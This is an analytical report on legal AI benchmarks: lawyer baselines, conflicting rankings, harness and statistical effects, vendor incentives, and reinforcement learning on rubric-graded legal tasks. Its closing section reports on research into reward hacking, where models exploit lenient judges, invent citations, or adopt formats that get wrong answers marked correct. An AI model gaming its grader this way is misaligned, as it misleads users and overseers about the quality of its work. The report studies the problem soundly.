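The lawyers lost some marks for real mistakes. One question in the February study was how many lawyers represented Elizabeth Holmes, the founder of Theranos, when she testified. The lawyers answered three, which is the number on page 2 of the transcript. But on page 14, two of the company's lawyers say they also represent Holmes as chief executive, so the right answer was five. In the drafting study, one lawyer wrote a penalty of 9% when the instructions required 10%.

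Other lost marks are harder to justify. In the February study, when Vals AI asked "Can this contract be terminated for cause or breach?", the lawyers correctly said that it could, but lost marks for not mentioning that the party in breach sometimes has time to fix the problem first. A client might well want to know that, but a busy colleague might want only a yes or no. The instructions gave the lawyers little information about who would read the answer or why, and the lawyers generally wrote the shortest answers.

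The marking was also more lenient toward answers with too much content than toward those with too little. In one redlining task, participants had to find the changes in a contract, and the only change was a new clause. The lawyers found it and briefly explained its effect. Harvey's long answer included the new clause along with many changes that nobody had made. A check for whether an answer mentions the new clause would pass both, although the lawyers' answer was far more useful.

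Human markers in the October study could deduct points for long-winded answers, but only from the 10% of the score given for clarity and presentation. The lawyers still lost marks for brevity. They scored 18% on a question about whether the Federal Trade Commission has authority over non-profit organisations, partly because they didn't explain the exceptions. On a California question about a "sponsor" who sells through an unlicensed broker, they understood that it concerned the sale of securities and scored 100%, while some of the AI products answered it as a real estate question.

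In the drafting study's high-risk tasks, 83% of the specialised legal AI tools' drafts and 55% of the general tools' drafts included warnings about legal risks. The lawyers gave no warnings. This could be a serious failure, since one task involved a penalty clause that might be unenforceable in New York, but a lawyer asked for a clause may send only the clause and raise the problem separately. To test whether lawyers notice risks, a benchmark builder should ask them to list any concerns along with the draft.

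For a fairer lawyer baseline, researchers would therefore tell everyone doing the tasks who will read the work and how much detail that reader wants. They would also pay lawyers for a realistic amount of time and report how many took part and the spread of their scores. Having several lawyers do each task is especially important, because otherwise the result may depend on which lawyer got which task.

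### Do higher scores mean more useful tools?

All these baselines compare, or seem to compare, AI with lawyers who work without it. In practice, a lawyer will usually check and correct the AI's work, so a firm needs to know how good the corrected work is and how long it takes to produce. Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz (2024) point out that earlier legal research had focused much more on what AI can do by itself than on how well it assists people.

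In Harvey's *Contract Intelligence Benchmark*, lawyers who used the company's review tables, which set out information from many contracts in a grid, routinely outscored both lawyers and models working alone by 5% or more. Harvey was evaluating its own product, and the result doesn't show whether a model with a higher score would have helped the lawyers more.

A firm could randomly assign its lawyers to two tools with different benchmark scores, give them all the same tasks, and record how long they take. Other lawyers would mark the work without knowing which tool each lawyer used. If the lawyers with the higher-scoring tool neither finish sooner nor do better work, the benchmark isn't measuring what the firm needs.

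The higher-scoring tool could easily lose. Suppose tool A gets 90% of its drafts right but gives no sources, so a lawyer needs an hour to check each one. Tool B gets only 80% right, but it links every statement to the relevant passage, so checking takes 20 minutes. If correcting a bad draft takes another 30 minutes, the average time per draft is:

tool A: 60 + 0.10 × 30 = 63 minutes

tool B: 20 + 0.20 × 30 = 26 minutes

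Lawyers seem to be aware of this. The drafting study also surveyed 72 legal professionals who use AI in their work. LawNext reports that, when asked what would make them use it more, 35% put easier checking first and only 21% put greater accuracy first.

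## Reading published results

In November 2026, two rankings of AI systems on Harvey's 120 private LAB tasks seemed to contradict each other. Vals AI put Google's Gemini 4 Argon first with 27.1% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra twelfth with 16.3%. Artificial Analysis put OpenAI's Astra for Law first with 20.8% and GPT-6.2 Astra second with 15.0%. A firm might buy from Google or OpenAI depending on which ranking it read.

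Yet GPT-6.2 Astra's two scores differed by only 1.3 points, or one to two tasks. Its rank changed because of the other systems.

### Why the two rankings disagree

The rankings don't list the same systems. Vals AI tested 44 models, but not Astra for Law. OpenAI's *Introducing Astra for Law* (2026) describes it as the company's Astra model combined with settings, tools and context for legal work. So the top two entries in the Artificial Analysis ranking are apparently a product and the model it uses.

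Eleven models beat GPT-6.2 Astra in the Vals AI ranking. Seven of them, including three Gemini 4 models, don't appear under the same name among Artificial Analysis' top 15 entries, so they either scored below 6.4% there or weren't tested. Artificial Analysis also lists a model once for each effort setting, which controls how much the model reasons before answering, so GPT-6.2 Astra takes four of the 15 places.

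Nine models appear in both lists, and most of the disagreement about them seems to come from Artificial Analysis' hallucination check, which Vals AI doesn't use. If a model averages h material hallucinations per task, and they are scattered at random, the share of its tasks with none is e^(−h), and only those tasks can score. This gives a rough prediction:

predicted Artificial Analysis score = Vals AI score × e^(−h)

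Meta's Muse Wonder Full, for example, averages 0.62 material hallucinations per task, so about 54% of its tasks should have none. Its Vals AI score of 23.3% would then fall to 12.6%, compared with its actual score of 13.1%. The table uses each model's highest effort setting at Artificial Analysis.

| Model | Vals AI score | Material hallucinations per task | Predicted score | Artificial Analysis score |
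|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 16.3% | 0.06 | 15.3% | 15.0% |
| Muse Wonder Full | 23.3% | 0.62 | 12.6% | 13.1% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 12.1% | 0.05 | 11.5% | 11.1% |
| Muse Wonder | 23.8% | 0.89 | 9.8% | 10.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 18.3% | 0.74 | 8.7% | 9.4% |
| Qwen 4 Max | 21.3% | 0.36 | 14.8% | 9.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7.1% | 0.03 | 6.9% | 8.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 5.0% | 0.75 | 2.4% | 7.2% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.3% | 0.09 | 5.7% | 6.9% |

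The prediction is within one point for five of the nine models. Using the predicted scores instead of the original Vals AI scores raises the rank correlation between the two lists from about 0.63 to 0.85. The prediction is furthest off for Qwen 4 Max. Its criterion pass rate is also 4.5 points lower at Artificial Analysis than at Vals AI, compared with a difference of less than one point for both Muse Wonder models, so something else in the Artificial Analysis test seems to have lowered its score.

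We can't tell from this calculation how Gemini 4 Argon would do. The model would need about 1.4 material hallucinations per task to fall from 27.1% to 6.4%. Such a fall is possible, since another Meta model, Muse Spark 1.3, averages more than that.

Which ranking to use therefore depends largely on whether a firm trusts the hallucination check, which an OpenAI model runs. The firm could have a lawyer review some of the statements the checker flagged in Muse Wonder's memos and look for false statements it missed in OpenAI's memos. If most of the flags are right and the lawyer finds no missed false statements, the Artificial Analysis ranking is the better guide for a firm that cares about invented facts.

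The remaining differences come from the harness, the judges and the settings. Vals AI gives agents Harvey's tools, along with ready-made instructions and scripts for producing Word, Excel and PowerPoint files. Artificial Analysis leaves these out and provides a simple tool for running code, because it wants to measure the model's own ability. The two testers could grade each other's finished documents to find out how much each difference matters. If Qwen's documents from the Vals AI test still did well with Artificial Analysis' judges, the harness or the settings would be the likely cause of Qwen's lower score in the Artificial Analysis test.

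### How much the harness can matter

APEX-Agents, a benchmark from Mercor, tests agents on long tasks from professional services firms. Mercor's harness gives models access to files through a set of structured tools. Harvey ran the corporate law tasks with a harness that let models work on the files directly with typed commands. Claude Fable 5 scored 7.7 points higher in Harvey's harness than in Mercor's, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 4.2 points lower. Those changes would turn a 10-point lead for GPT-5.6 Sol over Claude Fable 5 into a deficit of almost two points.

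Kimi K3, a Chinese open model, scored 58.8% in Mercor's published results and 67.5% in Harvey's harness. Harvey trained Kimi K3 further to make its own model, Tenet. It ran Tenet in its harness but used Mercor's published scores for the other models. Comparing Tenet with Kimi K3's published score therefore overstates the gain from training by 8.7 points. Harvey discloses all this, but only in an appendix.

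The effect can be even larger outside law. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a model can work out the rules of unfamiliar game-like environments. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% in the standard harness, where it carries forward only the notes it selects. In a harness that preserved its earlier reasoning, the same model scored 99.9% and cost less to run.

The most useful results for a buyer come from the harness most like the product its lawyers will use. A firm that plans to let a model work directly in a folder can learn from Harvey's APEX-Agents runs. If a firm buys a finished legal product, the vendor has already chosen the harness, so the bare model's score may be a poor guide to the product's quality.

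A model's score can also depend on its effort setting. Artificial Analysis reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scores 8.1% on medium effort and 15.0% on maximum, while its cost per task rises from $2.49 to $6.35. Claude Fable 5.2 gains less than one percentage point from the same change, although its cost per task rises from $9.67 to $39.84. A vendor may advertise the score from the highest setting but run its product on a cheaper one, so a buyer should ask which setting the product uses.

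### Scores from different versions

A benchmark can also change while keeping its name. When Artificial Analysis launched its LAB ranking in July 2026, Claude Fable 5 led with 14.2%. Artificial Analysis has since changed the tasks and judges and added the hallucination check, so that score can't be compared directly with the 7.2% that its successor, Fable 5.2, scores in the current version. If Fable 5 had hallucinated as often as Fable 5.2 does now, the check alone would have cut its score to about 6.7%.

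Scores can rise because the test was repaired as well as because models improved. In Harvey's first results, from May 2026, the best model completed 7.1% of the tasks, and the leader at Vals AI in November completed 27.1%. Repairs could explain part of this rise, but the 17 unsolvable criteria can't explain much of it. Even if they had made 17 of the 120 tasks impossible, removing them would have raised 7.1% to only about 8.3%.

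Changes to the harness are harder to account for. When an agent's history becomes too long for the model, Vals AI now shortens it instead of letting the run fail. It also limits how much text a tool can return at once. None of the five models that Harvey tested in May is in the current Vals AI ranking, so nobody can use them to compare the two versions. Models have surely improved a lot since May, but exactly how much is uncertain. Rerunning two or three of the old models on the current harness would help to measure the improvement.

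A score's definition can change. Vals AI used to count a criterion as met only if both judges passed it. It now averages the two judges' pass rates, so a criterion that only one judge passes counts as half. This change raises the criterion pass rate for the same work but doesn't affect the all-pass rate.

### How much is luck

A benchmark is a sample of the tasks that it could have contained. With a different 120 tasks of the same kind, every model would get a somewhat different score. The standard error measures the typical size of this variation:

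SE = √[p(1 − p) ÷ n]

Here p is the share of tasks the model completes and n is the number of tasks. Gemini 4 Argon completed 27% of 120 tasks, so the standard error is √(0.27 × 0.73 ÷ 120), or about 4 points. The usual 95% range is about two standard errors either way, so the model's true rate on such tasks could plausibly be from 19% to 35%.

The difference between two models' scores is more uncertain than either score alone, because both vary. The top five models at Vals AI score between 23.3% and 27.1%. The standard error of that 3.8-point gap is about 5.6 points, so the gap could easily be due to chance. By this calculation, the highest-ranked model that is clearly worse than Gemini 4 Argon is GPT-6.2 Astra, in twelfth place. In the Artificial Analysis ranking, Astra for Law is clearly ahead only of entries ranked sixth or lower.

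This is slightly too pessimistic, because all the models attempt the same tasks. An unusually hard task lowers every model's score, and comparing the models task by task removes this effect. If the first model completes 32 tasks and the fifth completes 28, with 24 in common, then the first alone completes eight tasks and the fifth alone completes four. The standard error of the difference falls to about 2.9 points, but the gap of 3.3 points is still too small to rank them.

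When scores are this close, cost and speed are better reasons to choose one model over another. Muse Ember, another Meta model, scored 25.0% in Vals AI's testing, cost 12 cents per task and took six minutes. Gemini 4 Argon cost $10.55 per task and took 29 minutes. Muse Spark Open also scored 25.0% but took almost four hours.

A small test can also make a tiny improvement sound large. Harvey reports that Tenet completes 20% more of LAB's contracting tasks than Kimi K3 does, but the difference is one task out of 50 private tasks, or two percentage points. Harvey was more careful with the hardest PRBench questions, where it described a rise from 36.0% to 36.8% as not statistically significant.

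The simplest remedy is a larger test. A builder would need almost 2,000 tasks to reduce the standard error to one percentage point at a score of 27%. Mercor says that LAB and its contracting extension have 1,749 public tasks, which is close to that number, but developers can train on public tasks.

### Five tasks per practice area

Both rankings also report results by practice area. LAB's private set has only five tasks in each of its 24 areas, so the standard error of an area score is about 20 points for a model at 27%.

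A model that has a 27% chance of completing any task, whatever the area, will complete none of the five tasks in an area about 21% of the time (0.73⁵), and three or more about 13% of the time. Across 24 areas, it will typically look useless in five and very strong in three, although it's equally good in all of them. A tax partner who rejects a model because it failed all five tax tasks may be reacting to bad luck.

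Artificial Analysis shows these results as a coloured grid, in which green marks the highest score in each area and red the lowest. The colours show only relative position, so a green score and a red score can differ by a single task.

Averaging over many models doesn't make up for having too few tasks. The 44 models at Vals AI complete an average of 30.5% of the five energy and natural resources tasks, more than in any other area. This is good evidence that these five tasks are easier than the others in the set, but showing that AI is better at energy law would require more energy tasks.

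LawSites' *Some Thoughts on Harvey's Launch of LAB, an Open-Source Long-Horizon Benchmark* (2026) suggests asking vendors for their results in one practice area. A firm that does this should ask for results on LAB's public set. With about 52 tasks per area, the standard error would be about 6 points. That is precise enough to tell a very good product from a very bad one, if the vendors haven't trained on the tasks.

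### Does a different model lead in each field?

Grupen and colleagues (May 2026) divided LAB's practice areas into three groups of equal size and found that a different model led each one. Claude Opus 4.7 led in corporate transactions and funds, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in privacy, tax and private client work, and GPT-5.5 in regulated industries and emerging companies. They concluded that no single model is enough for legal work and that the strongest products will use several.

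The overall scores were 7.1% for Opus 4.7, 5.4% for Sonnet 4.6, 4.2% for Opus 4.6, 2.1% for GPT-5.5 and 0.8% for Gemini 3.5 Flash. These scores are consistent with a test of 120 tasks, each graded by two judges. If that was the design, Opus 4.7 completed 8.5 tasks and GPT-5.5 completed 2.5, counting a task as half when only one judge passed the work. So GPT-5.5 could have completed at most 2.5 of the roughly 40 tasks in the group it led. If the judges had failed two more of its memos, it would have completed almost none of them.

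It would still be a little surprising if GPT-5.5 led a group of practice areas by luck, since Opus 4.7 completed more than three times as many tasks overall. But there are over 1.5 billion ways to divide 24 practice areas into three equal groups, and Harvey doesn't say whether it chose the groups before it saw the results. Harvey's explanation, that GPT-5.5 does better at research because it searches more, could be right, but with so few completed tasks it's closer to a hypothesis than a finding.

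In the same announcement, agents that revised a draft after checking it scored 1.5 points higher on average, and those that returned to the source documents scored 0.3 points higher. Even with 1,000 runs, half with a given habit and half without, the standard error of such a difference would be about 1.2 points at these low completion rates, so the 0.3-point difference could be due to chance. The 1.5-point difference is more plausible, but better models may revise more often, in which case making a weak model revise might not help it much.

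Harvey could test the claim about specialisation properly by fixing the groups in advance and using the criterion pass rate, which gives thousands of observations instead of a handful. Or it could check whether the same models lead the same groups on the public tasks.

### Who gains from a good result

Harvey, which built LAB, is a large company with a product to sell. In September 2026, it raised $550 million at a valuation of $15.5 billion, and one of its founders said it had more than $400 million in annual recurring revenue (Ambrogi, 2026, *Harvey Raises Another $550M At A $15.5B Valuation*). Low scores for general models on LAB help Harvey argue that law firms need more than a general model. The conclusion that legal work needs several models also suits Harvey, which, according to Contrary Research, chains models together and gives each a different part of the job.

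Harvey also competes on its own test. It trained Tenet on about 1,750 tasks with the same structure as LAB's, and reports that Tenet came second on LAB's private tasks and first on the private contracting tasks. No outside tester had published a ranking for the contracting tasks at the time, so all the scores on those tasks come from Harvey.

Harvey also has ties to the companies whose models LAB tests. LawSites lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Mistral among the contributors that Harvey acknowledged. OpenAI has the most ties. Its Startup Fund was one of Harvey's first investors, and Harvey can build its products on Astra for Law. Harvey's president, Gabe Pereyra, who co-wrote the LAB announcements, praises GPT-6 Astra's output in *Harvey turns legal context into stronger drafts with GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a customer story on OpenAI's website.

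None of this shows that anybody changed a score, and some of the evidence suggests that nobody did. In Harvey's own May results, GPT-5.5 ranked behind three Anthropic models. Harvey also gave its private tasks to two outside testers, one of which ranked OpenAI's best general model twelfth. The greater risk probably comes from choices that look reasonable individually, such as which tasks to include, which harness to use and which results to emphasise.

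OpenAI's advertisement *Astra for Law leads in legal intelligence* (2026) announced first place in the Artificial Analysis ranking on November 17, in an evaluation "spanning 24 areas of law". The claim is true, but the winning system failed about four tasks in five, and each area had five tasks.

### Vendors that withdraw or stay out

A published ranking of products may also leave out the weakest results. LexisNexis, one of the largest legal research companies, opted out of Vals AI's February 2025 study of legal tools. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* reports that all the market leaders were missing from the October study of legal research, and that vendors who had signed up for the research tasks chose not to be included. According to Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval*, at least one large vendor took the test and then chose not to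 publish its results.

Vendors have some legitimate reasons not to take part. Vals AI collected the answers in July 2025 and published in October, and a product can improve a lot in three months. A vendor might also think the questions suit its rivals better. Artificial Lawyer adds that famous companies have more to lose, since losing by even one point would be bad publicity. It finds these reasons only partly convincing, because the vendors that did take part faced the same delay.

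When low-scoring products withdraw from a benchmark, the published average can rise substantially. If six products score 60%, 65%, 70%, 75%, 80% and 85%, and the two below 70% withdraw, the average rises from 72.5% to 77.5%, and readers will think legal AI is better than it is. The average is more misleading when the missing products are the ones most lawyers use. A missing vendor isn't necessarily a bad one. A buyer can ask the vendor for its results or run the published questions on the product during a trial.

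### Should public institutions run the tests?

In *There is no free benchmark*, Guha and colleagues argue that these problems come from the institutions that do the testing, and that better methods alone won't solve them. The organisations with the money and access to test legal AI well have a stake in the results, while the independent ones lack money, expertise or access. Academics can test rigorously, but they usually have to publish their questions, which lets developers train on them.

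A vendor's choices can shape a score. An academic study found that a Thomson Reuters research tool, which the company had promoted as "avoiding" hallucinations, hallucinated on 33% of the study's questions. Thomson Reuters responded that its internal testing had found an error rate of about 10%. Both figures could be correct for different sets of questions, but the company didn't publish its questions, so nobody can tell. Another vendor, Paxton AI, advertised an accuracy of over 94% on a "Stanford Hallucination Benchmark". The task was to recognise whether one case explicitly overruled another, which programs that only count words can do almost perfectly.

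A vendor can also test many versions in private and publish only the best result. Guha and colleagues report that a few favoured companies could do this on Chatbot Arena, a popular ranking based on users' votes. The gain can be large even if no version is better than the others. If ten versions would each complete 20% of LAB-like tasks in the long run, and each takes a different test of 120 tasks, the best score will be about 25.6% on average. The gain would be smaller if all ten took the same test, because an unusually easy or hard set of tasks would tend to raise or lower all their scores together.

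Guha and colleagues suggest three solutions for different budgets. With a lot of money, an independent body could run regular tests on private data, like the US government's tests of face recognition. With roughly a tenth of that, a consortium could divide the work. Public bodies would lead in choosing the tasks, academics would design the tests, law firms would contribute money and lawyers, and developers would give technical help. With a hundredth of the largest budget, a funder could pay for small, targeted tests, starting with tools for people who can't afford a lawyer.

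Each has weaknesses, as they acknowledge. A federal agency may struggle to test knowledge of state law. The largest firms in a consortium could steer the tasks toward their own work, and members might insist on delaying publication so that outsiders don't benefit without contributing. Some of the academics also have commercial ties. Guha has consulted for Snorkel AI, which helps Harvey build benchmarks, and another co-author advises AI companies.

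The vendors' best argument is that they actually build benchmarks. Guha and colleagues write that no public benchmark exists for large parts of legal practice, including drafting briefs and redlining contracts. The journal accepted their paper in October 2025, and by the time it appeared in July 2026, Harvey had released LAB, which includes tasks of both kinds that anyone can inspect and reuse. A public body might have taken years. Vendors also need accurate tests for their own development, because a company that misjudges its product will make bad decisions. Guha and colleagues accept this point about internal testing.

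But a vendor that needs accurate tests for its own use can still be selective about what it advertises. Harvey currently writes the tasks for LAB and outside testers run them, which is a reasonable compromise. Outside testing makes the scores harder for Harvey to tilt, but Harvey still decides which tasks count as legal work. Having a panel of law firms and public bodies choose the next set of private tasks would address much of this problem at a modest cost.

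### A checklist for published scores

Before relying on a published result, a reader can check these points:

- Which systems did the tester include, and did any vendor withdraw? A first place means little if the main competitors are missing.
- Is the entry a bare model or a product, and at which effort setting? The buyer should be able to get the same configuration at an acceptable price.
- What does the score count? An all-pass rate, a criterion pass rate and a score with a hallucination check can rank the same systems differently.
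- Do all the scores come from the same version, harness and judges? If the harness differs, even a lead of 8 points may have nothing to do with the model.
- How many tasks are there? With 120 tasks and scores near 20%, treat gaps of less than about 10 points as ties unless the tester has compared the systems task by task.
- How many tasks stand behind a claim about one practice area? Ignore the claim if the answer is five.
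- Did the tester choose the groups and measures before seeing the results? If it doesn't say, look for the same pattern in a second set of tasks.
- Who wrote the tasks, who ran the test, and what does each of them sell? Give more weight to a result that goes against the interests of whoever published it.
- Does a second tester find the same thing? If not, find out what the two did differently before choosing which to believe.

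## Training models on rubric-graded legal tasks

A benchmark task with a rubric contains most of what a developer needs to train a model: an instruction, files and a way to mark the result. The model attempts the task several times, and an LLM judge marks each attempt. Software then adjusts the model to make it more likely to work as it did in the better attempts. This is reinforcement learning, which developers already used for mathematics and code, where a program can check the answer. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) extended it to medicine and science by using rubric marks as the reward, the number that training is meant to increase. In relative terms, its best version beat training on a judge's overall rating by up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a science test.

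### How marks become a training signal

Harvey's Tenet, announced in August 2026, is the most prominent legal example. Its roughly 1,750 LAB-style training tasks have 50 criteria each on average. The base model, Kimi K3, made eight attempts at each task, and an older model, Kimi 2.6, marked them. Harvey describes a reward with three parts, which one can write like this:

reward = a × (criteria met ÷ all criteria) + b × (issues solved ÷ all issues) + c × (1 if the work meets every criterion, otherwise 0)

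Harvey doesn't publish the weights or say when an issue counts as solved. Suppose that a is 0.5, b is 0.3 and c is 0.2, and that solving an issue means meeting all of its criteria. A task has ten issues with five criteria each, and the model makes three attempts:

| Attempt | Criteria met | Issues solved | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete memo | 50 of 50 | 10 of 10 | 0.50 + 0.30 + 0.20 = 1.00 | +1.35 |
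| Overlooks one issue entirely | 45 of 50 | 9 of 10 | 0.45 + 0.27 = 0.72 | −0.32 |
| Misses one detail on each of five issues | 45 of 50 | 5 of 10 | 0.45 + 0.15 = 0.60 | −1.03 |

The last column is the training signal. It shows how far each attempt is above or below the average of its group:

advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

Here the average reward is 0.773 and the standard deviation is 0.168. The software raises the probability of the choices that led to the first memo and lowers the probability of those that led to the other two, even though the second memo meets 90% of the criteria. If the first attempt had been a blank page with a reward of zero, the second memo's advantage would have been +0.89.

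The weights also affect what the model learns. A partner might prefer the third memo to the second, because filling in five details is easier than discovering a missing issue, but training with these invented weights would push the model toward memos like the second.

When every attempt in a group gets the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the task. This is a good reason not to train on the all-pass rate alone. Kimi K3 completes 10.8% of LAB tasks. If the training tasks are equally hard, at least 40% of groups of eight attempts would contain no perfect attempt (0.892⁸ ≈ 0.40), so every attempt in those groups would get a reward of zero.

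Near-ties can also turn a tiny difference in score into a large advantage. If three attempts earn 0.72, 0.72 and 0.73, the best one has an advantage of +1.41, more than the perfect memo got above, because of a single criterion that the judge may have marked wrongly. Harvey therefore has near-tied groups marked again. It also gives a small reward to attempts that are shorter than the others in their group.

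Each update to the model used 64 attempts, eight at each of eight tasks. Few law firms could do the same on their own, because the whole project took about 150 Nvidia B300 chips and two months.

### How much Tenet improved

Fireworks AI's *Post Training Kimi K3 with Harvey for Long Horizon Legal Work* reports the results of its training run with Harvey. The all-pass rate on LAB's private tasks rose from 10.8% to 19.7%, or from about 13 to 24 of the 120 tasks. The cost per task barely changed, from $5.62 to $5.92. If each score comes from one run of the 120 tasks, the standard error of the difference is about 4.6 points, so the improvement is probably real but its size is uncertain.

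Some of the gain may also come from the harness. Harvey took the untrained Kimi K3's score from Vals AI but ran Tenet itself, with an added tool for declaring the work finished. Kimi reports that Kimi K3 scored 26.7% when Artificial Analysis tested it in its own, simpler harness, which is 16 points above its score at Vals AI and higher than Tenet's score in Harvey's test. The judges differed too, so this doesn't show that the training made the model worse. But Harvey should run both models in both harnesses before crediting the training with all nine points.

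Gains on other benchmarks were small. Training added only one task on LAB: Contracts (11.3% against 9.3%) and made no significant difference on PRBench's hard questions. PRBench tests professional reasoning without giving the model a folder of documents, so training seems to have improved how the model handles files more than its legal reasoning.

Harvey also says the gains carry over to benchmarks not used in training. Tenet scored 74.0% on the corporate law tasks in APEX-Agents. Fireworks AI reports this as a gain of 15.2 points over Kimi K3's published score, but the gain is only 6.5 points over the 67.5% that Kimi K3 scored in Harvey's harness.

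Redline Bench, from the legal company Crosby, has models negotiate a contract over several turns by marking up drafts. Tenet scored 55.5% in Crosby's standard harness, against 49.3% for Kimi K3. Two outside tests therefore show a gain of about six points, which is decent evidence that the training carries over. The Redline Bench result is easier to interpret because Mercor, which built APEX-Agents, also helped create Tenet's training data. Even if no tasks overlap, the APEX-Agents rubrics may share a style with those used in training.

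### What the models learned

Harvey had trained an earlier model, GLM-5.1, with the company Applied Compute. They used LAB's public tasks and kept 180 of them for testing. According to Harvey's *Training a Legal Agent With Applied Compute*, the criterion pass rate on those tasks rose from 85.3% to 91.3% and the all-pass rate from 5.9% to 12.6%.

The 180 tasks have about 10,000 criteria between them, so the trained model met roughly 600 more. Harvey traced many of the newly met criteria to three habits:

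- Giving exact figures accounted for 243. The untrained model often rounded numbers in the middle of a calculation, such as 1.9 to 2.
- Always producing an output file accounted for 185.
- Sticking to the documents, instead of inventing findings, accounted for 70.

The second habit has little to do with law. Each task has about 56 criteria, so a model can meet 185 more criteria by submitting good work on three or four tasks where it previously submitted nothing.

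One task asked for a memo on the purchase of a company called Prism. Before training, the model loaded more than 200,000 characters from a single spreadsheet, wrote its own script to create the Word file, and focused on the wrong acquisition. The script failed, and the model's work met 6.1% of the criteria after 104 tool calls. After training, the model searched for specific phrases, cited an email by its date, and met 80.3% of the criteria with 42 tool calls.

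A smaller experiment changed reading habits in the opposite direction. In Harvey's *Post-Training Open Legal Agents With Baseten Research*, 40 updates raised the criterion pass rate of Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, from 42.5% to 63.0%. Before training, the model relied on keyword searches and seldom read a document to the end. Afterward, it made 67% fewer searches and read over 20% more text. The reward covered only the finished work, not how the model read the files, so each model apparently corrected the reading habit that was lowering its score.

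### Training or a better harness?

A student project at Stanford tested how much of the improvement is possible without any training. The students built a harness that identifies the type of legal task, links each finding to a source, records the findings before drafting, and then checks and repairs the draft. With this harness, the criterion pass rate of an unchanged Qwen3.5-9B rose from 40.3% to 69.1% on 188 test tasks.

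They also trained the model in LAB's ordinary harness, with a reward of 0.8 times the share of criteria met plus 0.2 for meeting all of them. This raised its score to 67.5%, almost as high as with the special harness. A version trained to imitate work done in the special harness scored 39.9% when run without it. None of these versions completed any task, so the choice between them matters little to a firm that needs finished work.

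The special harness also lowered GPT-5.5's score from 85.5% to 75.6%. A fixed procedure can help a weak model organise its work but prevent a strong one from using a better approach. Applied Compute's *Training a State-of-the-Art Legal Agent with Harvey* (2026) reports that a general improvement to the harness in the GLM-5.1 project helped most models do much better, but GLM-5.1 stayed about the same until it was trained to use the new harness.

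On LAB Diligence, which has huge data rooms, training improved scores more than the harness did. The best ordinary system met 43.8% of the criteria. GLM-5.2 met 46.1% in a harness where one agent delegates reading to others. After Harvey trained GLM-5.2 on examples of its own most thorough work, the model met 60.1%, mainly because it delegated more of the reading.

A cheaper option is to let a weak model call a strong one. In an experiment by Fireworks AI, GLM-5.1 could call Claude Opus 4.7 when it was uncertain, and it did so less than once per task on average. With those calls it completed 18 of 100 LAB tasks for $368 in total, compared with 12 on its own. Claude Opus 4.7 completed 14 on its own for $954. The four-task lead over Opus could be luck, but the combination cost less than half as much. A firm should probably try changes like this before it pays for training.

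### Choosing what to train on

Benchmark results also help developers decide which training tasks to add. GLM-5.1 improved most in antitrust, followed by intellectual property and energy, and got slightly worse in structured finance. Harvey suggests adding tasks in the areas where the model got worse, which had the fewest training tasks. Those areas also had the fewest test tasks, so some of the losses may be due to chance.

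The difficulty of training questions matters as much as their subject. In *Autodata*, Kulikov, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) had a model write legal questions and rubrics from court opinions and other public documents. The questions were too hard for the small model they wanted to train, which averaged 15.9%. On many questions, four or five of its five attempts scored zero, so the model could learn little from comparing them.

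They then added a loop in which other models attempted each question and a judge suggested changes. The loop typically took four rounds and produced shorter questions that focused more on applying the law. The small model now averaged 28.3%, and its attempts at the same question varied more.

Training on 2,800 of the improved questions raised the model's score on PRBench's legal tasks from 28.0% to 44.1%, compared with 37.7% for the same number of unimproved questions. The model trained on improved questions also outscored a model about 100 times its size that hadn't had this training, which scored 40.4%. GPT-5 graded these answers, while a different model did the grading in training, so the improvement doesn't depend on how one model grades. But only the small model had been trained on rubric-graded tasks. The loop's judge could also see how models had scored on PRBench, which may have made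 the questions more like the test. No lawyer compared the answers, so it is too early to conclude that the small model does better legal work.

A developer can also train a model to imitate successful attempts, without comparing good and bad ones. When Fireworks AI did this with Kimi K2.6, an older model, the number of completed tasks rose from 11 to 15 out of 100 and the criterion pass rate from 86.3% to 87.6%. Reinforcement learning raised the criterion pass rate to 88.6%, but most of that improvement appeared in a single update near the end, so it may be partly noise.

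In its work with Baseten, Harvey trained a student model to imitate perfect work produced by a stronger model that could see the rubric. It found that the examples shouldn't include the judge's comments, because the student would learn to respond to a grader that isn't there in real use. So the stronger model had to notice and correct its mistakes in its own words.

### How models exploit a rubric

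A rubric only approximates what makes work good, and training pushes a model toward whatever earns marks. Researchers call it reward hacking when the marks rise but the work doesn't improve.

Sahoo and Shenk demonstrated this in *Better Call Reward* by training a model with a deliberately crude reward for citations, legal jargon and length. They tested it on 320 yes-or-no questions from LegalBench. The share of usable answers fell from 90% before training to 10.9% afterwards. Overall accuracy fell from 50% to 7.2%, because long, evasive answers full of citations scored higher than short correct ones. The trained model's citations were implausible 89.3% of the time, and many were slightly altered names of famous cases. No serious developer would use this reward, but the result shows how far a model can drift when its reward doesn't require an answer.

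Real rubrics are harder to exploit, but models still exploit them. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models on medical and science questions with either a weak or a strong judge. They had three leading models check each criterion that the training judge had newly begun to pass. With the weak judge, all three rejected 39% of these passes early in the medical training and 65% by the end. With the strong judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21%.

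The judges made three kinds of mistakes, about equally often. They passed an answer on a criterion when it met only part of the criterion, only implied the required point, or covered the right topic without making the specific claim. All three could easily happen in law. For the criterion about Pinnacle's 30-day deadline, a weak judge might accept "Crestview should seek Pinnacle's waiver before closing". A model trained with this judge would get no extra reward for working out the deadline.

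Judges can also reward style. *When the Judge Gets Played* (2026) describes a model whose score on factual questions rose without any gain in knowledge. The model had learned a format, with headings, bullet points and a section labelled "Key context", that led the judge, GPT-4o, to mark wrong answers correct. The paper reports that only 6.7% of the answers marked correct contained the right answer.

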